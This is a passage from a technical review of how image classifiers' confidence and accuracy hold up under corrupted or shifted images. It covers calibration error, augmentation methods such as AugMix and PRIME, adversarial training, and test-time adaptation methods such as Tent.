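A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a classifier that ignores the image and always returns the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, its confidence would be 10% on every image, and it would be right 10% of the time.

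### Why confidence can stay high

With two classes, a gap of 5 between the logits already gives a softmax confidence of 99%, whether or not the image resembles anything in the training set. Training also tends to widen the gap on images the network already labels correctly, because the loss, −log p_y, keeps falling as the gap grows.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks whose non-linear steps only replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces. If we move away from the training data in a straight line, we eventually enter a piece that we never leave, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Suppose there are two classes with equal logits, and one logit grows by 0.5 relative to the other with every step. The confidence is then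 62% after one step and 99.3% after ten.

This argument applies only loosely to altered photographs. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can move only a limited distance from the training data, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. Many networks also contain normalisation layers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses a theory of very wide networks to show that one such layer keeps the outputs bounded at any distance. But bounded logits can still have a lead of 5, so normalisation doesn't rule out high confidence.

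### Rotated digits and corrupted photographs

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. This changes the confidence but not the predicted label. With T = 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 51% instead of 67%. The developer chooses T using labelled images held back from training, which are normally unaltered.

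Ovadia and colleagues tested whether temperature scaling and other methods still give reliable probabilities when the images change. They first rotated and shifted MNIST digits by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell about equally for all the methods, but the quality of the probabilities fell by different amounts. Temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than almost every method except leaving the network unchanged. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight instead of one value, gave the best probabilities on strongly altered digits but was the least accurate on ordinary digits.

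They then applied 16 corruptions at five severities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives, in percentage points, the median ECE over these 80 altered test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
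| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Dropout switches off random units and averages the predictions over many passes. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. Temperature scaling helps, but one fixed temperature can't suit both a clear photograph and a badly degraded one.

Ensembles gave the most reliable confidence on corrupted images and were also the most accurate. If one network gives 90% to "cat" and another gives 90% to "dog", their average gives each at most 50%, so disagreement lowers the confidence. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from extra computing capacity. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Variational inference was the best method on MNIST but was hard to get working on ImageNet,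 so results on digits were a poor guide to the best method for photographs.

### Calibration in newer models

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some newer networks, ConvNeXt and the transformers BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on clean ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points. If its confidence was too low in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%. As ImageNet-C's corruptions became more severe, the calibration error of these models fell, while that of older models such as ResNet-50 rose.

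Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall even when confidence doesn't track accuracy more closely. If fog lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 66%, its confidence would go from 9 points below accuracy to 4 points below, which lowers the error even though confidence fell less than accuracy. Part of the improvement therefore comes from confidence that was too low to begin with. Hekler and colleagues also found that corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy by less in the newer models, so low initial confidence isn't the whole explanation.

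Correcting the underconfidence can remove this safety margin. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 9.4 to 1.6 points, but it increased EVA's ECE by 3.4 points at the highest corruption severity. The pattern also depends on the training data. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 pictures of skin conditions, even ConvNeXt and BEiT became worse calibrated as corruption increased.

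Results are similar for changes that arise naturally, such as a different hospital scanner. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembling improved the calibration of both. For single models, including some unrelated pictures of textures when choosing T helped. However, better calibration on changed images often came with worse calibration on familiar ones. A method that lowers confidence everywhere has this effect because it also lowers confidence where the model is still accurate.

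Large pretrained models can still be badly overconfident on corrupted images. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures, training only a linear classifier on each encoder's features. Artificial clouds lowered average accuracy from 84% to 34% at the third of five severities and to 15% at the fifth, where they covered the whole picture. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 4 points on clean pictures to between 32 and 82 at the fifth severity, depending on the encoder. Complete cloud cover may make low accuracy unavoidable, but a classifier could still give its predictions low confidence.

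Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions normally raises the accuracy of the rest, but it barely did so under the heaviest cloud. Temperature scaling didn't help either. Ensembles helped only partly, perhaps because their members shared an encoder, with all its errors, and differed only in the final linear layer. Ovadia and colleagues had trained ten complete networks.

Researchers can measure a multimodal model's confidence from a number it writes in its answer or from the probabilities it assigns to the answer's words. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared these measures in two small open models, using 100 food photographs with four possible labels each. Severe darkening lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, from 99% to 22%, but its written confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition.

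The word probabilities were more informative under milder changes. Ferdous measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% means that confidence carries no information. In four conditions with 7 to 13 errors each, that chance was 91% to 96% for the word probabilities and 50% to 69% for the written confidence. Those error counts are small, and under severe darkening the word probabilities reached only 62%.

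Larger tests also found overconfidence, but they corrupted sound and text as well as images, so it is unclear how much of it came from the images. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), the average expected calibration error (ECE) of four models rose from 5.8 to 10.5 points when all three inputs were corrupted. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning made overconfidence worse, with six of eight models at or near 100% confidence regardless of the corruption.

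### Drifting towards one answer

These results support the common view that networks err with high confidence. But Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a constant as images become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction that a network could make without looking at the image:

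f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

where L is the training loss and y_i are the training labels. For an ordinary classifier, f* gives each class its frequency in the training set, so with ten equally common classes every class gets 10%.

The eight datasets included corrupted CIFAR-10 images and sketches of ImageNet classes. The more reliably a simple classifier could tell a test set from the training images, the closer the network's predictions were to a constant prediction.

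A layer multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, giving Wφ + b. After training, Wφ is large only for a few combinations of features, mostly those that training images produce. An unfamiliar image produces features that lie partly outside these combinations, so Wφ is smaller. The shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer until the biases, which are the same for every image, largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage for rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. They also calculated that if the features in a late layer were zero, the networks' output would be close to the class frequencies. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) traces this constant output to the bias terms, which push networks towards it early in training.

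Suppose 75% of the training images show dogs and 25% show cats, and the final layer's biases are 1.1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". A clear picture of a cat adds −3 to the "dog" logit and 3 to the "cat" logit, so the network predicts "cat" with 99% confidence. If noise shrinks both contributions to a tenth of their size, the logits become 0.8 and 0.3, and the network predicts "dog" with 62% confidence. If the image contributed nothing, the network would predict "dog" with 75% confidence.

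This is consistent with the proof by Hein and colleagues, which concerns a different way of leaving the training data. Moving ever further in one direction makes the input grow without limit, and the features can grow with it. Rotation or blur keeps the pixel values in their usual range but rearranges them into patterns that the weights respond to less.

Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs with many dimensions, such as images, and their comparisons require roughly the same mix of labels in each test set. Their theoretical analysis covers only simplified networks. They also found exceptions. Adversarial digits produced larger features than ordinary digits and moved the predictions away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur caused the expected drift, but impulse noise raised the estimated age. They suspect the network treated the uneven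 texture as wrinkles. If so, a corruption can strengthen a prediction when it resembles a feature the network uses.

A classifier's predicted probabilities can move towards the class frequencies and still be overconfident. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 30% while confidence falls from 90% to 60%, confidence goes from matching accuracy to exceeding it by 30 points.

The constant can be a confident answer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that drifting to a plausible constant is in some respects more dangerous than producing an extreme output, because it raises less suspicion. Classifiers face this risk when one class is very common. If 95% of the training scans are healthy, a network that extracts no information from a degraded scan may report "healthy" with 95% confidence.

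A different training target can make a network decline to answer when its outputs drift toward their training averages. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift to these averages declines, because 0 is higher. These networks declined more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers almost never declined.

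### Confidence when two labels are correct

Low confidence doesn't always indicate a likely error. When a 3 and an 8 overlap, softmax can't give both more than 50%, however clear they are, because its probabilities sum to 100%. If either label counts as correct, a classifier that always answers with 50% confidence and is always right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 50 points, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

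Independent sigmoid outputs remove this limit by converting each logit separately:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

| Logits for 3, 8 and 1 | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, −5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 99%, 99%, 1% |
| −1, −1, −11 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 27%, 27%, 0% |

The softmax probabilities are the same in both rows, whereas the sigmoid outputs distinguish strong evidence for both digits from weak evidence for either.

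However, the sigmoid only converts each logit to a probability, so it can't correct the logits if training on single digits has caused evidence for a 3 to lower the logit for an 8.

### Can a user notice the loss without labels?

If a classifier stayed calibrated, its average confidence on new images would equal its accuracy, and no labels would be necessary. Since it usually doesn't, researchers have developed other estimates:

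- **Difference of confidences** uses the change in average confidence. If a model was 90% accurate on labelled images and its average confidence has since fallen from 95% to 80%, the estimate is 75%.
- **Average thresholded confidence** sets a threshold on labelled images so that the share above it equals the accuracy. If 90% of those images had a confidence above 0.7 and only 65% of the new ones do, the estimate is 65%.
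- **Agreement** compares the labels that several models give. On many datasets, agreement between models falls along nearly the same line as accuracy, so its fall indicates how much accuracy has been lost.

Agreement between two models also sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If they agree on 70% of images, at least one is wrong on each of the other 30%, so their accuracies average at most 85%. Agreement doesn't set a lower limit, because both models can make the same mistakes.

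In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models once by estimated accuracy and once by true accuracy. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Test images | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
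|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Objects from unusual viewpoints | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays, worst patient group | −0.75 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The better methods work well on artificial corruptions but much less reliably on many natural changes. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues had found no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones, which helps explain why agreement fails there.

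Shortcuts also cause failures. In a training set of celebrity portraits, most blond people were women, and models confidently labelled blond men as not blond. No method achieved a correlation above 0.7 on these men. An estimate based on confidence can't detect errors that the model makes with high confidence.

A high correlation also doesn't show whether a particular model is still reliable. If every estimate were 30 points too high, the ranking would still be perfect. A user could use the ranking to choose among models, but not to detect that the chosen model had become unreliable. Labelling even 100 randomly chosen new images is a safer check, since it measures an accuracy near 70% to within about 9 points, whatever kind of change has occurred.

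## Do training on altered images and adapting at test time help?

Geirhos found that training a network on distorted images may help it only with the exact distortion used in training. A ResNet-50 trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a separate random amount to every pixel. A ResNet-50 trained on uniform noise was also close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

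Training on more kinds of distortion didn't help with unseen noise either. Geirhos trained networks on eight kinds of picture at once, leaving out one of the two noises. These networks did well on all eight, but they correctly labelled only 11% to 14% of pictures with the noise left out of training. Guessing among the 16 classes would give 6.25%. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the pictures still contained enough information to classify most of them.

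### How strong should the noise be?

The failure may be partly due to the strength of the noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that Geirhos used far stronger noise than they did. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ordinary photographs and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in every batch (the small group of images a network processes before each adjustment of its weights). With a well-chosen noise strength, this method outperformed almost every earlier defence on ImageNet-C, and it also improved performance on corruptions other than noise.

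Leaving half of the images clean matters. If an image has d pixel values and the noise has standard deviation σ, the length of the noise vector is almost always close to σ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.05 nearly always has a length of about 2.8. A network that sees this noise on every training image is never trained on weaker noise or clean images.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that a network trained on noise of one strength had its lowest loss near that strength, and higher loss for both weaker and stronger noise. Adding noise to only half of each batch raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 80.5% to 85.0%, and on clean images from 92.5% to 93.2%.

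Rusak and colleagues also trained a small second network, the generator, to produce the noise. It converts random numbers into whatever noise pattern most disrupts the classifier, within a fixed total strength, while the classifier trains on the results. The classifier could lose its robustness to earlier patterns as the generator changes, so a fifth of each batch gets noise from older versions.

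### Mixing several mild changes

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, use a wide variety of altered images and also train the network to give consistent answers. For each training picture, the method does the following:

1. It applies a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of brightness levels. It does this three times, always starting from the original.
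2. It averages the three results, using random weights.
3. It blends this average with the original picture, using another random weight.
4. It repeats the first three steps to make a second altered picture.
5. It trains the network to label the original correctly and to give all three pictures similar probabilities.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, and the three chains change it to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.36. Blending this with the original, which gets a weight of 0.6, gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.36, or about 0.62. Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, and blending keeps the result close to the original.

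The consistency term in the last step is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the network's probabilities for the three pictures and M is their average, then

JS = (1/3) Σ_i Σ_k p_i(k) · log(p_i(k) / M(k))

where k runs over the classes. If the network gives "cat" 90%, 80% and 40% and "dog" the rest, the divergence is about 0.11. It is zero when all three predictions are the same.

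AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. The network's predicted labels also changed less often between neighbouring frames of the ImageNet-P sequences, and the mean flip rate fell from 57.2% to 37.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded noise, blur and changes in contrast, colour or brightness from the training operations, so the network was not trained on ImageNet-C's corruptions.

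They also tested the parts of the method separately, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| One random chain per picture | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the consistency term | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, without the consistency term | 13.1% |
| AugMix | 11.2% |

Random chains alone account for almost two thirds of the improvement. Mixing and consistency each help further, and they help most together.

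### Filters, warps and colour curves

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) replaces AugMix's list of operations with three broad families of random change: filters, smooth warps, and curves that map each colour value to a new one. Each family is as random as possible for a chosen average strength and smoothness. It chains these changes together and blends the results with the original image, much as AugMix does.

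They compared it with AugMix and DeepAugment, a method that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. DeepAugment passes each picture through a network that outputs images, after randomly disturbing that network's weights and signals. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 38.1% |
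| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| PRIME | 77.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5% | 59.9% |

The best combination raises accuracy by almost 22 points on corrupted images and lowers it by less than one point on clean ones. Its mCE is 51.3%, close to the 50.7% of the best ConvNeXt in the 2026 comparison of corruption scores, although that ConvNeXt is much more accurate on clean images.

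Small differences between methods reported in separate papers mean little, because the training schedules differ. In Modas and colleagues' comparison, for example, AugMix has an mCE of 65.3%, three points better than in its original paper.

Modas and colleagues also tried each of PRIME's families alone, using a smaller network and 100 ImageNet classes. Colour curves raised accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 67.4%, although the training images contained no added noise. A rapidly varying colour curve can give nearly equal pixels quite different values, which leaves the blended image grainy and can therefore prepare the network for noise.

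### Training on the worst small change

Adversarial training adds the small change that does the most damage instead of a random one. It looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δ| ≤ ε

where L is the loss and ε limits the size of the change δ. For every training image, the method first estimates the most harmful δ from the gradient of the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that image.

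Earlier studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. In the AugMix comparison, it hardly improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and raised the average error on clean ones from 5.4% to 17.3%. Kireev and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ε, the limit on how much each training image can be changed. With the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value, their network scored 73.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, slightly below an ordinary network's 74.6%. With a limit of 1/255, it scored 82.7%. Limiting the total length of the change instead gave 83.4% and also lowered the calibration error on corrupted images from 16.6 to 10.5 points.

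Adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch did slightly better, at 85.0%, though the test includes noisy images, which favour this method. Adversarial training improved accuracy in all four groups of corruptions, but training with Gaussian noise lowered it for weather and digital corruptions.

On larger photographs, the benefit almost disappears. Kireev and colleagues' best version raised accuracy on corrupted images from 100 ImageNet classes from 47.5% to only 48.4%. PRIME, with a network of similar size and the same number of classes, raised accuracy from 49.7% to 71.6%.

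### How close is the training to the test?

Training can make a network more robust to a corruption even when that corruption is excluded from the training images. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, none of the training methods blurred the pictures, but those that shifted or warped them made networks much more robust to motion blur, while colour changes didn't help. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture looks a lot like motion blur.

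To measure such resemblance, the paper represents each alteration t by the average change it causes in an ordinary network's features f̂:

f(t) = E_x[ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

The minimal sample distance is then the distance from a corruption's average features to the closest alteration in a large random sample A of the training alterations:

d = min |f(a) − E_c[f(c)]|, over all a in A

where c is the test corruption at its various random settings. If three sampled alterations lie at distances of 9, 7 and 1, the minimal distance is 1, although their average distance is 5.7. The minimum is the better predictor because a network needs only a few similar examples. When the training set mixed impulse noise with motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

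The researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, though not for brightness, training methods with a smaller distance generally had a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

This suggests that improvements should be smaller on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C-bar tests this with ten corruptions chosen for their distance from those in ImageNet-C, at strengths that make them about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows how many percentage points each training method removes from that network's error.

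| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Pictures repainted in artistic styles | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Rusak and colleagues' learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method of altering training images helps less on the new corruptions. Adding noise to patches of the images loses almost all of its benefit, whereas AugMix and DeepAugment, which use a wider range of alterations, keep more than half of theirs. Robust networks that didn't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent loss, so the smaller benefits aren't simply due to the new corruptions being harder.

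Even the remaining improvements depend on which corruptions the test includes. Without blue noise and checkerboard, AugMix's advantage on ImageNet-C-bar falls to about 3 points, and training with noise in patches gives almost no advantage.

Modas and colleagues applied a similar measure to PRIME. They altered each picture 100 times at random, and PRIME's closest alteration was, on average, less than half as far from ImageNet-C's corruptions as AugMix's. They suggest that this may explain PRIME's higher accuracy. PRIME may cover more of the corruptions that could occur, or its alterations may happen to resemble the 15 in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C is consistent with both explanations. Deliberate tuning to the benchmark is less of a concern, because Modas and colleagues set the strengths of the alterations by looking at the altered pictures.

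Training on altered images can also reduce errors on pictures that nobody altered with software. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tested networks on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. Training on speckle noise, a narrower alteration, lowered the ImageNet-R error only to 62.1%.

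The same study found a clear limit to these training methods when it tested networks on photographs of shop fronts. Networks trained on pictures from North America had roughly twice the error on pictures from France, whichever method was used. Random filters and warps don't reproduce the differences between North American and French shop fronts.

### Does invariance spread from common classes to rare ones?

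The studies above altered pictures of every class. In practice, a training set may contain thousands of rotated examples of one class and five pictures of another. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found that a network mostly doesn't transfer its ability to ignore rotation from the large class to the small one.

They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated each training picture once, by a random angle, and removed pictures until the largest class had 4,828 examples and the smallest had 5. Then they measured how much a further rotation changed the network's probabilities, using the average Kullback-Leibler divergence:

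D = E[ Σ_k p(k|x) · log(p(k|x) / p(k|x′)) ]

where x is a test picture and x′ its transformed copy. A fully invariant network scores zero. If the probability of the favoured class falls from 90% to 60% in a two-class problem, the divergence is 0.23.

The divergence was much higher for small classes than for large ones. The same happened in separate experiments with background brightness and stroke thickness. Rotation affects all characters in the same way, so the network could in principle have applied what it learned from the large classes to the small ones.

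Small classes also contain fewer original pictures of characters, which alone could explain the result. Zhou and colleagues checked this by giving every class the same number of original pictures and varying only the number of transformed copies. The pattern remained, so it depends largely on how many transformations of each class are in the training data.

Showing the rare classes more often during the later part of training made the network more invariant but left a clear gap, because repeating five rotated pictures adds no new angles. Rotation is simple to fix, since software can rotate the rare examples too, but other changes, such as a new background, are harder to program. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained an image generator to learn the variation from the whole dataset, without class labels, and used it to alter pictures from the rare classes. This worked for brightness and stroke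 thickness and improved accuracy on unbalanced sets of traffic signs and CIFAR images. They did not try to make the generator learn rotation, because they knew of no similar model that had done so.

### Keeping the early layers from changing

Two methods from 2026 try to make the network's first layers more stable instead of relying on altered training pictures. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a network's features for clean and corrupted pictures throughout training. In the first layers, the two sets were most similar early in training, then grew steadily less alike.

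Two changes to training aim to prevent this. One freezes the first layers early in training and lets the rest continue. The other returns the first layers to a saved earlier state partway through, then trains them very slowly. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing, and from 39.2% to 43.1% with the return to earlier weights.

The network may not first acquire robust features and then lose them. Yang and colleagues froze the first layers of a smaller network at different points from 0 to 40 epochs (passes through the training set), and robustness was slightly better the earlier they did so. If freezing at 0 epochs left these layers with their random starting weights, the benefit doesn't depend on anything the layers had learned. It may come from keeping the layers from fitting the details of clean images too closely.

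The other method, Suppress and Diversify, replaces unstable kernels, as described earlier. Yang and colleagues report that it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%. With strong data augmentation, it reached 46.3%, and the method that returns to earlier weights reached 46.5%. These improvements are much smaller than PRIME's, but both methods take little extra computation and can be combined with training on altered images.

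Such combinations may also improve robustness to only some corruptions. Adding Suppress and Diversify to AugMix lowered mCE from 72.8% to 68.1% on ImageNet-C but raised it from 74.8% to 75.4% on ImageNet-C-bar. Adding the return to earlier weights had the same effect, lowering mCE from 71.7% to 68.9% on ImageNet-C and raising it from 74.0% to 75.1% on ImageNet-C-bar. Clean accuracy also fell, by 1.3 and 2.0 points respectively.

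### Recomputing what the network expects

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using the new pictures themselves, without their labels. Its simplest form uses batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that puts each feature on a standard scale:

h′ = γ · (h − μ)/σ + β

Here h is the feature's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training, the network computes μ and σ from each batch. At test time, it normally uses values stored during training, which may be wrong for corrupted images.

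Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and 3 for dogs, and the training set contains equally many of each. The stored mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Fog then halves every value and adds 3. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the normalised values are as follows.

| | Raw value for cat, dog | Normalised value for cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures | 1, 3 | −1, 1 |
| Fog, stored statistics | 3.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
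| Fog, recomputed statistics | 3.5, 4.5 | −1, 1 |

With the stored mean and standard deviation, even a cat in fog produces stronger evidence for "dog" than a clear picture of a dog does. Recomputing them from the foggy pictures gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and using these values restores the original features exactly. Real corruptions also change features in less regular ways, which recomputing can't undo.

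A mean from only a few pictures is unreliable, so Modas and colleagues combine the old and new statistics:

ẑ = N/(N + n) · z_old + n/(N + n) · z_new

where z is the mean or the standard deviation, n is the number of new pictures and N sets how much weight the old value gets. With N = 16 and eight new pictures, the new statistics get a weight of one third. This raised PRIME's accuracy on 100 corrupted ImageNet classes from 71.6% to 75.3%.

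When an ordinary network's statistics were recomputed from 400 corrupted pictures alone, its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. AugMix reached less than that without adaptation (60.7%) but 73.0% with it. Much of the loss under corruption therefore comes from features on the wrong scale, which fits the earlier finding that retraining only the scales and shifts recovers much of the accuracy on blurred images.

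These scores aren't directly comparable with those of unadapted networks, because adaptation uses information about the test corruption.

The same arithmetic shows when recomputing the statistics should fail:

- **Changed class proportions:** If a batch of clear pictures contains only dogs, every value is 3 and so is the new mean. The normalised value is 0, and the evidence for "dog" disappears.
- **Mixed corruptions:** If half of the pictures are clear and half are foggy, the four raw values are 1, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Their mean is 3, so a clear dog gets 0 while a foggy cat gets about 0.4. The cat now looks more like a dog than the dog does.
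- **Small batches:** With a single picture, this feature would always equal its own mean. Real networks also average over positions in the picture, which helps, but the estimate still depends heavily on what that picture shows. With Modas and colleagues' formula, one new picture gets a weight of only 1/17, which limits both the harm and the benefit.

### Training for more certain answers

Tent, a widely used method from 2021, also adjusts the learned scales γ and shifts β. Without labels it can't compute the usual loss, so it reduces the entropy of the predictions instead:

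H = −Σ_k p_k · log p_k

Entropy is high when the network divides its probability among several classes and low when it assigns most of it to one. For example, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for 90% and 10%. After each batch, Tent slightly adjusts the scales and shifts to lower the average entropy.

Tent minimizes the entropy of a model's predictions at test time. This helps if most of the initial predictions are correct, because making them more certain also tends to move related, doubtful images towards the right class. If the predictions are wrong, Tent makes the errors more certain, so lower entropy is not evidence that accuracy has improved.

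Tent's objective does not prevent a network from answering "dog" with 100% confidence for every picture, which would give an entropy of zero, the best possible value. The danger grows over long runs because each adjustment starts from the result of the last one, so a long series of dog pictures can push the network further towards this failure. Later methods add safeguards. For example, EATA skips pictures with very uncertain predictions and penalises changes to important weights, while RMT takes its targets from a second copy of the network that changes more slowly.

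In their two 2026 papers, Yang and colleagues tested several methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with the network adapting continuously. They used both ordinary networks and networks trained with their own training methods.

| Adaptation | Ordinary training | Suppress and Diversify | First layers frozen early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5% | 31.9% | not reported |
| Tent | 37.3% | 38.3% | 37.4% |
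| EATA | 42.1% | 42.6% | not reported |
| RMT | 42.2% | 44.2% | 43.8% |

Tent raises accuracy by about 6 points over recomputing the statistics alone, and EATA and RMT add almost 5 more. More robust training improves every score by at most 2 points on these heavily corrupted images. The best combination still mislabels more than half of them.

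## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

A design choice can make a network better at classifying one kind of altered image and worse at another. Global average pooling, which discards the positions of features, makes a plain convolutional network better than the capsule network at classifying shifted, rotated and sheared digits but much worse at classifying overlapping ones. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* gives no score for the pooled network on overlapping digits, so the exact size of that gap is unknown.

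### Why discarding position has both effects

Suppose a network has two feature maps, one for loops and one for straight strokes, and its final layer receives the average of each map. Moving a 9, which has one loop and one stroke, by a few pixels moves the responses in both maps but doesn't change their averages, so the final layer receives the same input. If the final layer instead had a separate weight for every position, it would receive the responses at new positions, where those features may never have appeared in training.

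When digits overlap, averaging each feature map can lose the information needed to identify them. If the feature maps detected only loops and strokes, a 9 overlapping a 0 would give the same averages as an 8 overlapping a 1, because each pair has two loops and one stroke. No final layer could distinguish these pairs using only the averages. A layer with separate weights for each position could, because the two loops of an 8 lie one above the other. Real feature maps respond to more specific shapes, so their averages keep more information, but they still lose the arrangement of those shapes.

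Several parts of the capsule network involve a similar conflict. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each part adds, calculated from experiments that changed one part at a time.

| Part of the capsule network | Transformed digits | Overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | −3.5 | +3.2 |
| Separate matrices for each small capsule | −13.1 | +6.8 |
| Shrinking of vectors | +13.1 | +6.0 |
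| Decoder | +0.1 | +3.1 |
| Its own loss function | −1.1 | +2.1 |

The experiments in the transformed-digits column began with a simplified network that had no routing and shared its matrices, while those in the overlapping-digits column began with the complete network. Still, three of the five parts help with overlaps and hurt with transformations, and only shrinking vectors clearly helps with both.

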